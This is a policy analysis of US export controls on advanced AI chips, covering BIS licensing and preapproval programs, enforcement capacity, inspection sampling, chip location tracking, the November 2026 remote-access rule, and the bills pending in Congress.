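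McGuire's percentage is correct for November but unfair to officials who decided in the spring, because Alibaba, Baidu and BYD joined the Pentagon's list only in June. When the licenses were approved, Tencent was the only listed buyer, with 150,000 chips, or about 17% of the total. Its approval is harder to defend, because the Pentagon had listed it more than a year earlier. The listing did not legally prevent a license, since the Pentagon's list is separate from the Entity List, but it was another department's published judgment about the buyer. The released information doesn't include the reviewers' reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the Defense Department objected.

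Even a careful reviewer would miss some risky buyers. The House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to Lutnick in January that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had operated openly as a commercial business. Nothing in the public record marked it as a military contractor when Nvidia gave it technical support. The committee now considers it a threat, partly because of a later study of Chinese military procurement records. Neither a license officer nor a preapproval committee could have used that evidence at the time, but a system that reexamines its buyers might act on it later.

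### What the reviewers have to work with

Departments share information poorly partly because BIS keeps its reports on whether foreign companies are genuine on a classified website. GAO found that few people at the Defense and Energy Departments had access to the site, and that Energy officials sometimes did not know a report existed.

GAO also learned that BIS had changed licenses after the other departments agreed to them. Defense officials identified seven licenses from which BIS had removed conditions without consulting their department, which they discovered only while searching old files for precedents. BIS told GAO that it had eventually imposed the conditions on two of the licenses. For the other five, it said the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made or concerned items and uses outside the application. The ability to attach conditions is a main advantage of licensing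 over the UAE list, and BIS weakens that advantage when it drops conditions without telling the department that wanted them, though seven licenses are a tiny share of the total and BIS's reasons may be sound. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to consult first.

BIS rarely visits a company before deciding on a license. It conducted 54 pre-license checks worldwide in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 565 for every check. Most applications don't need a visit, since many buyers are well known. A young installer with no visible business seems a good candidate for one, though officials need Beijing's permission to inspect in China.

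Experienced staff are also leaving. Former officials said in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* that up to 50 skilled employees had left in 18 months, including the department's key experts on chips and on diversion. BIS was already slow to process licenses, and the remaining officers could easily save time by examining each application less closely.

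Congress can review some of this work. Rep. Gregory Meeks's office (2025) announced in December that he and Senator Warren had used the Export Control Reform Act to demand information on the planned H200 sales. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* describes a newer law that requires Commerce to report annually on certain licenses and end-use checks involving listed companies. Those reports probably would not have covered the H200 approvals, because the January rule excludes buyers on the Entity List.

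### Few of the approved chips shipped

A license permits a sale but doesn't require one. In February 2026, BIS's enforcement chief told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). By May, about ten companies had clearance to buy H200s, but none had received any. In July, Kessler testified that a very small quantity had shipped, compared with licenses worth roughly $10 billion (Legis1, 2026). Nvidia said in November that it had stopped these sales but gave no reason.

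The Chinese government seems to have limited the shipments more than the US government did. It approved few purchases because it wanted to promote Chinese chips and disliked Trump's arrangement. Tang and Tran mention reports that it sometimes made companies buy a minimum number of Chinese chips before importing foreign ones.

Because there were few deliveries, the approvals have affected security much less than one would expect from the headline figure. The small number doesn't excuse a poor review, because BIS could not count on Beijing to turn the chips away. With so few deliveries, the H200 licenses also provide almost no evidence about whether licensed buyers in China would obey the license conditions.

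### Inspectors and penalties

An end-use check is a visit by US officials to confirm that an exported item is where the exporter said it would be and that the buyer is using it as promised. BIS completed 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, up from 1,509 in 2023 and 1,033 in 2013. Almost all of the 2025 checks (1,786) took place after delivery. They covered every kind of dual-use good, from machine tools to electronics, and BIS does not report how many involved AI chips.

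Export control officers at US embassies and consulates did about 88% of the 1,840 checks. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reports that there were 12 of these officers in June 2025, with a plan for 30. If 12 officers did that share of the checks, each averaged about 135 a year, or one every two working days including travel and paperwork. That pace might be enough to find a machine tool in a factory but not to audit a data center with 100,000 chips.

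Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas, a figure that may include staff other than export control officers, and asked for funding to increase that to 65. The 370 extra enforcement positions he requested would more than double the size of the enforcement unit. Peters (2026), his assistant secretary for enforcement, made the same case in February, testifying that violators "exploit our limited numbers" by increasing diversion and using more complicated networks.

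Peters also wanted larger fines. The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 or twice the value of the illegal sale, whichever is higher. He compared this with penalties of up to about $1.2 million per violation under the arms export law. The comparison is misleading for big chip orders, since twice the value exceeds $1.2 million for any sale above $600,000. A better argument for higher fines is that the expected fine can be smaller than the profit. The maximum fine on a $10 million illegal sale is $20 million, so a seller with a one-in-ten chance of being caught faces an expected fine of at most $2 million. A seller with a profit margin above 20% would still make money on average, though the risk of prison or of losing the right to export might deter it.

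BIS has become tougher on the violators it catches. Its cases produced about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, compared with $16 million in 2024, and indictments rose from 112 to 162. In February 2026 it fined Applied Materials $252 million, the legal maximum, for sending chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. The largest recent civil penalties concerned chipmaking tools and design software, so they are better evidence of BIS's willingness to punish companies than of its ability to find missing AI chips.

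### Suspicious sites and a year without listings

One former Commerce employee told CBS News that the department's enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia where buyers had received Nvidia chips, but that its leaders took no action. All four former officials who spoke to CBS did so anonymously, and some may have had grievances against those leaders. The article doesn't describe what the officers saw or name the sites.

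Other evidence supports part of the account. BIS added nobody to the Entity List between October 9, 2025 and November 2026, when it listed Megaspeed and six other companies. That was the first gap of a full year since 2008. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticized Commerce for not following through on chip enforcement that other departments had supported. BIS also took 17 months to list Megaspeed after visiting it. Prosecutors sometimes delay public action to avoid alerting a suspect, but US agents had already interviewed a Megaspeed executive during the visit, according to MeriTalk.

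Diplomacy is a plausible reason for the freeze. Legis1 links it to a trade agreement that Washington and Beijing reached in Busan, under which BIS suspended for a year a rule extending Entity List restrictions to listed companies' affiliates. At the July hearing, members of both parties complained that trade talks had taken priority over enforcement. The freeze would have weakened either licensing system, because even after an inspector found an empty data center, other sellers did not have to stop selling to the buyer until the department's leaders agreed to list it.

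In November BIS took a different approach and added license requirements for whole countries. It chose Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries because it saw a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). BIS also threatened consequences for other countries that tolerate evasion.

### What a random inspection could prove

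Inspectors can detect missing chips in a large data center by checking a random sample, which takes less time than counting every chip. Suppose a buyer has received 10,000 chips and 100 of them (1%) are missing. An inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random from the delivery records and asks to see those chips. Each has a 99% chance of being present, so the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding that at least one chip is missing.

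The number of chips officials need to check hardly depends on the size of the site. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips were missing, checking 300 at random would still give about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This is an advantage of selling to a few large buyers, because officials can inspect a very large data center with about as much work as a smaller one.

The method depends on how the inspector chooses the chips. Data center chips usually come in servers of eight, and someone stealing them would probably take whole servers. An inspector who saved time by checking all eight chips in each of 38 servers would see 304 chips but sample only 38 servers.

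| Share missing | Chance of discovery, 300 chips chosen separately | Chance of discovery, 38 whole servers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 17% |
| 1% | 95% | 32% |
| 5% | Almost 100% | 86% |

The sample also has to come from the seller's delivery records, because an inspector who picks 300 machines from those in the server hall will miss any that the buyer has sold.

Real inspections often don't meet these conditions. BIS has no routine, complete record of where each chip went. Buyers usually know that inspectors are coming, and a host government can restrict the visit. A company with several sites could move servers between them ahead of the inspectors, unless all the sites were inspected at once. Inspectors would also have to check that the servers were not imitations like those alleged in the Super Micro case.

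Officials cannot detect remote use by counting chips, even if the count is perfect, and they must still be able to check an owner's claim that a missing chip is broken or in a repair shop.

### Tracking chips by location

Location verification, such as the ping times that BIS suggested for National VEU companies, could help check on chips between visits. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the method is harder to fool if the chip also proves its identity cryptographically, as modern AI chips can. The server can then verify that the right chip answered and not a substitute. Researchers have demonstrated this with H100s.

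Tang and Tran report that early versions of location checks can place a chip only to within a few hundred miles. That could distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shenzhen, about 1,600 miles away, but probably not Hanoi from Nanning, China, about 200 miles away. They see the checks mainly as a way to decide which chips to inspect, such as those that stop responding. A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet, so a failure to respond is useful evidence only if the owner is required to keep the chip responding.

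In February 2026, Nvidia's location software seemed to work only on Blackwell-generation chips, and Nvidia said it could not use the software to disable a chip. If the software still works only on Blackwell chips, it can't track the H200s and H100s already in use. G42's planned tracking system would also record what the chips do, but G42 would run it.

As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Chipmakers would also have to report credible signs of diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defense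 bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

As of December 4, 2026, the measure was not yet law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the final defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. She wrote that the measure now calls for either location tracking or an inventory monitoring mechanism. Inventory monitoring could be weaker if Commerce accepted inventories that the owner compiles, as it would have under the Data Center VEU.

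Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require specialized companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can report processors' locations for US government audits, which weakens the argument that tracking can't be done, at least for chips the software supports. But this is Nvidia's own policy, so it doesn't bind AMD's customers, and Nvidia can drop it unless Congress or BIS adopts a similar requirement.

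## Rules that combine preapproval and licensing

American policy on AI chips has never relied on preapproval or licensing alone. The BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 makes many buyers wait for licenses, exempts others because they are American, and keeps the list of named recipients in the UAE. Some other combinations are already in use, some were drafted and dropped, and some are before Congress. They differ in how long an honest buyer waits, what officials learn about the chips, and whether officials can stop a sale before it happens.

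### Licenses for five more countries

BIS issued the November rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Johnson reported that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS can revise the rule afterward.

Sellers now need a license to send advanced computing items to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS reviews applications case by case. According to National Law Review (2026), it considers national security, foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how closely the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. BIS can add more countries. Norway and South Africa are not among the five, although The Information had reported that they would be covered, according to The Tech Portal's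 *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

Most of the chips in the known diversion cases went through these countries, and officials can now question such orders before the chips leave. But honest companies in all five countries now have to wait for these overstretched officials.

A sale to the five countries needs no license if the company that finally receives the chips, or the one that uses them, has its headquarters in the United States or has an ultimate parent that does. The seller must still report the sale to BIS by the first business day of the next month. The report covers the parties and their parents, the destination, any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS would therefore learn of a delivery on January 4, 2027 by February 1, whereas under the Data Center VEU it might not have known until mid-July.

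This exemption preapproves buyers without BIS vetting them. A company qualifies based on where it is headquartered, regardless of its security or record. That matters little for Microsoft, which BIS would probably approve anyway, but it matters more for a new company with an office in Texas and a rented building in Malaysia, because only the seller checks such a buyer before delivery. American courts can punish the owners later, and BIS might notice a large purchase by an unknown company in a monthly report, but by then the chips would have left.

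The November exemption also seems looser than the one for the UAE, which requires the consignee and all end users to be on the list. Law firms summarize the November exemption as applying if the consignee *or* the end user is American. Under a literal reading of that summary, a Malaysian owner could receive chips without a license as long as an American company was going to use them.

### Renting chips to Chinese companies

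The rule's other main requirement applies worldwide. A seller needs a license if it knows that the items are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau, or with parents there. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold works out to

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

For a newer chip with twice the TPP, the number would be 375.

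Suppose the order of 10,000 H200s is for an American company's data center in Malaysia. The sale needs no license under the five-country requirement. But the seller needs a license for the order if the company will rent 800 of the chips (12.8 million TPP) to Alibaba, though not if it will rent out only 700 (11.2 million TPP). WilmerHale notes that BIS made no exception from this requirement for data centers run by American companies.

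BIS tried to prevent the obvious ways around the threshold:

- **Splitting the chips between sites.** Data centers count together if a network lets them work as a single pool. Two sites that each rent 400 H200s to Chinese customers are under the threshold separately but over it if they are linked.
- **Using a middleman.** A Singaporean customer counts if it trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.
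- **Changing customers later.** If a data center takes on a large Chinese customer years after delivery, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs its authorization, even if the current owner did not import the chips. Sellers have to warn buyers about this in writing.
- **Assembling servers abroad.** US-origin chips remain covered after someone builds them into a foreign-made server.

A Chinese company could still stay under the threshold by renting 700 H200s at each of ten unconnected data centers. It would struggle to train one large model across them, but it could use them to run a finished model for its customers. Because TPP is a rate, the threshold also limits how many chips a company can use at once, but not how long it can use them. Renting 700 chips for a year stays under the threshold and provides about 6.1 million chip-hours, while renting 7,000 for a month exceeds it and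 provides about 5.1 million.

A seller must obtain information about the data center's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data center can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centers to forbid restricted use and resale in their contracts, and to keep a running total of the computing power each customer group receives.

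This makes private companies gather information that BIS doesn't have the staff to collect. But most of it will stay in their files, because BIS sees it only if a company applies for a license or the agency asks for the records. Officials will know less about who is renting chips than they would have learned from the half-yearly customer reports under the October 2024 Data Center VEU, at least for the operators in that program.

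The requirement does not apply to computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, as long as the seller reports the arrangement to BIS. The official definition refers to "SI tools" because, as NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) explains, the government has called AI "super intelligence" since an executive order in September. The Legal 500 thinks the exception may help some social media and e-commerce companies. The exception will be hard to police because the same chips can rank videos and train chatbots. Katten warns that the rule's introduction seems to limit the exception to 90 days for data centers that already serve such systems.

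BIS reviews applications for remote computing case by case, but it has not said what factors it will weigh. The Legal 500 takes this to mean that BIS is open to granting licenses. By contrast, BIS would presume denial of a license to sell the chips to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. Alibaba therefore has a better chance of using the chips if a Malaysian company owns them. This difference is defensible only if the owner would notice and report misuse.

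### The transition, and rentals before the rule

Data centers that already provide more than 12 million TPP to such companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. At BIS's average pace in 2025, an operator that applies after December 17 would miss the deadline. A data center that continues without a license faces "future export restrictions". The Legal 500 notes that BIS has not explained what happens to a data center that applies but does not receive a license within the 90 days.

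BIS also claims that some past rentals broke the rules. Since October 2023, sellers have needed a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in China, wherever the chips go. BIS now maintains that this rule always covered exports where a Chinese company bought the chips indirectly or remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. If a Chinese company rented 6,000 of a data center's 10,000 chips in 2024, the seller would have needed a license. If it rented 4,000, only the new requirement would apply. According to Holland & Knight, BIS wants companies that exported chips without a required license to report themselves.

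BIS's position surprised lawyers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes it as retroactive, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting out computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable". BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. That advice is technically consistent with BIS's position, since it was about the rental service and the 2023 requirement is about exporting the hardware. But a careful seller in 2024 could easily have read the advice as permission.

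Preapproval is also worth less to a buyer if the agency that grants it may later reinterpret what it allowed.

### The preapprovals that BIS kept

The November rule abolished the Data Center VEU but kept the older General VEU and the exemption for Approved Entities in the UAE. BIS thus removed a program with detailed security terms and kept a list whose public text has almost none.

Recipients in the UAE that are not on the list need licenses, but The Legal 500 reports that BIS reviews their applications under a presumption of approval. A private Emirati company therefore has a better chance of approval than a Malaysian one, whose application BIS reviews case by case. BIS can still learn about each Emirati sale beforehand and refuse it.

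The Legal 500 also states that being on the list does not override the new data center requirement. A seller must therefore ask G42 about its customer checks, and G42 puts its own supply at risk if it refuses to answer. This is the first public duty to look into who rents the listed companies' chips, although it falls on the sellers.

BIS also used preapproval for chip designers. A Chinese front company can avoid buying Nvidia chips by designing its own and ordering them from a manufacturer such as TSMC. BIS already presumed that certain advanced chips were restricted data center chips unless the manufacturer or packager could show otherwise. The November rule removes some of the ways to show this. It also requires a license, regardless of destination, before a manufacturer or packager can transfer certain advanced chips for a designer that BIS does not treat as "approved" or "authorized".

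According to Holland & Knight, only designers based in Taiwan or in two groups of mostly allied countries (A:1 and A:5) can be "authorized". Israel is in neither group, and the firm expects immediate disruption for companies there that are not already "approved". The UAE joined A:5 in July, so this rule does not exclude Emirati designers.

### Reactions to the rule

Supporters of tighter controls welcomed the rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, called it "an important step" that showed the United States was serious about loopholes China had used for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Chinese companies apparently also expected the rule to work. The Tech Portal cites a Reuters report that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity at overseas data centers before it arrived.

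Nvidia had lobbied against it, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. This is plausible for Chinese companies that would otherwise rent American chips and may now rent Chinese ones, but less so while China's chipmakers can't meet demand at home.

China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it would take necessary measures, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The Malaysian government, whose data centers have the most to lose, was more cooperative. Its trade ministry had said days earlier that Malaysia would not let itself be used to get around export controls, and The Vanguard USA reported that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If Malaysia shares those figures, US officials could compare them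 with sellers' records, and a data center that uses far less electricity than its chips need would warrant an inspection.

The administration was divided. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue it. According to Global News, President Trump acknowledged tension between Treasury and Commerce over Megaspeed and suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. Yet BIS, part of Lutnick's department, will decide the new license applications. More licensing will stop more sales only if officials are willing to deny applications.

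### Annual licenses for Samsung and SK hynix

After Samsung and SK hynix lost their VEU status, BIS gave them annual licenses for their Chinese plants. An annual license is a compromise between standing approval and reviewing every order. The company waits for one decision and can then receive a year's supplies, and BIS can reconsider the terms before the next year begins.

This suits BIS's policy of keeping existing plants running without letting them expand, because BIS can compare a plant's planned purchases with its maintenance needs and exclude anything that looks like an upgrade. But a machine that breaks unexpectedly may need a part that nobody listed. The companies also face the same uncertainty every year that led them to test Chinese tools.

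Annual licenses could also work for AI chips. The four-hall Malaysian data center in the earlier example would need two, each covering 20,000 chips. With six-month reviews, a late renewal would double the postponed revenue to about $88 million.

In exchange, BIS would get a chance to count the first 20,000 chips and check the customer list before allowing the other half. An operator that had sold its first chips to China would lose the rest of its order, whereas under a preapproval without a quantity limit it could have received all 40,000 before any inspection. The arrangement works best if BIS decides renewals on time, since delays would also hurt honest operators.

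### The draft that tied scrutiny to cluster size

Early in 2026, the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have tied its scrutiny to the size of a buyer's cluster, a group of chips connected to work together. It withdrew the draft, so the idea has never been tested.

The diversion record supports giving large orders more scrutiny than small ones. Super Micro's buyer and Megaspeed account for most of the chips in Epoch AI's list of allegations, so officials who focused on the largest buyers would have been examining the right ones. Small buyers could have received chips quickly, and officers would have had more time for orders that fill a whole data center.

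The effectiveness of a rule like this depends on how it measures size. The buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly resold its servers, so it had no cluster of its own to measure. A reseller could also claim that its chips were for 50 small customers. To catch such buyers, BIS would have to add up everything a company and its affiliates had bought, as the AI Diffusion Rule did with its caps, rather than rely on the cluster described in each application. Lighter review for small orders would also have missed small schemes, such as the one involving 400 chips in the Florida case, but these matter much less for China's total computing power.

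The November rule requires a license above 750 H200-class chips, but it counts only the chips that Chinese and other restricted companies use. If a Malaysian bank rents 5,000 H200s for its own work, none of them count. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, because the AI Diffusion Rule let a buyer import more than twice as much without a license. That comparison is a little misleading, because the old allowance covered a buyer's own purchases in a year, while the new threshold covers computing power provided to restricted companies.

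### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act, introduced by Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, would extend export controls to foreign adversaries' use of American technology through cloud services. The House passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law by the time BIS issued the November rule. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

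The bill still matters, because the November rule may go further than the law allows. WilmerHale points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. BIS then issued much of the same policy without the bill. The requirement to get a license before shipping chips to a data center has fairly strong legal support, since BIS has long restricted exports according to their end use. It is less clear whether BIS can require a foreign company to get permission to keep renting out chips it already has. A company that challenged the rule in court would probably attack that part, and the bill, if enacted, would remove most of its argument.

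Global News reports that senators have proposed letting Congress review licenses to sell advanced AI chips to China. The proposals were still pending in mid-November. In the H200 case, such a review would have let lawmakers object to Tencent or ask about the installers while the applications were open, instead of months later.

Congressional review would also lengthen a process that exporters already find too slow, and lawmakers would bring their own politics to it. Because the proposals concern China, the review would affect relatively few sales, and those would be to some of the riskiest buyers. The same senators also want to track chips, which is the aim of the Chip Security Act, and to press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

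**Trusted companies.** Some lawmakers would instead exempt trusted companies from licensing. No such exemption has become law, though the November rule's treatment of American companies in five countries comes close. The effect of an exemption would depend on how companies qualify as trusted. If American headquarters were enough, the exemption would be easy to run but would protect against little except foreign ownership. If companies also needed outside audits, regular inventories and checks on their customers, the exemption would be much like the Data Center VEU, and the government would have to verify that they met all these requirements.

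### How the mixtures compare

The table rates each arrangement for an honest buyer and for the officials responsible for security. "Before" and "after" mean before and after delivery of the chips or, for the Korean plants, the equipment.

| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | Delay | Information for officials | Power to stop a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses for five countries | In force | Full license review | Buyer, quantity and use, before | Strong |
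| Exemption for American companies there | In force | None | Monthly reports, after | Weak, since nobody reviews the buyer |
| License for remote computing above 12 million TPP | In force; existing rentals have until February 17, 2027 | None below the threshold, full review above it | Customer checks, mostly kept by sellers | Strong if the seller learns who the customers are |
| UAE list | In force; G42's approval ends in April 2027 | None | Little that is public | Weak until BIS removes a company or lets its approval lapse |
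| Licenses for other UAE buyers | In force | Some, with approval presumed | Buyer, quantity and use, before | Moderate |
| Annual licenses for Samsung and SK hynix | In use | One review a year | A year's needs, before | Strong once a year |
| Scrutiny by cluster size | Draft withdrawn | Would have risen with size | Most about the largest buyers | Would have depended on how BIS counted |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House, not law | Depends on BIS's rules | Depends on BIS's rules | Would put BIS's power over rentals on firmer ground |
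| Congressional review of sales to China | Proposed, not law | Longer than now | Would also reach Congress | Stronger if Congress could block a license |
| Exemption for trusted companies | Proposed, not law | Little or none | Depends on the conditions | Weak without inspections |
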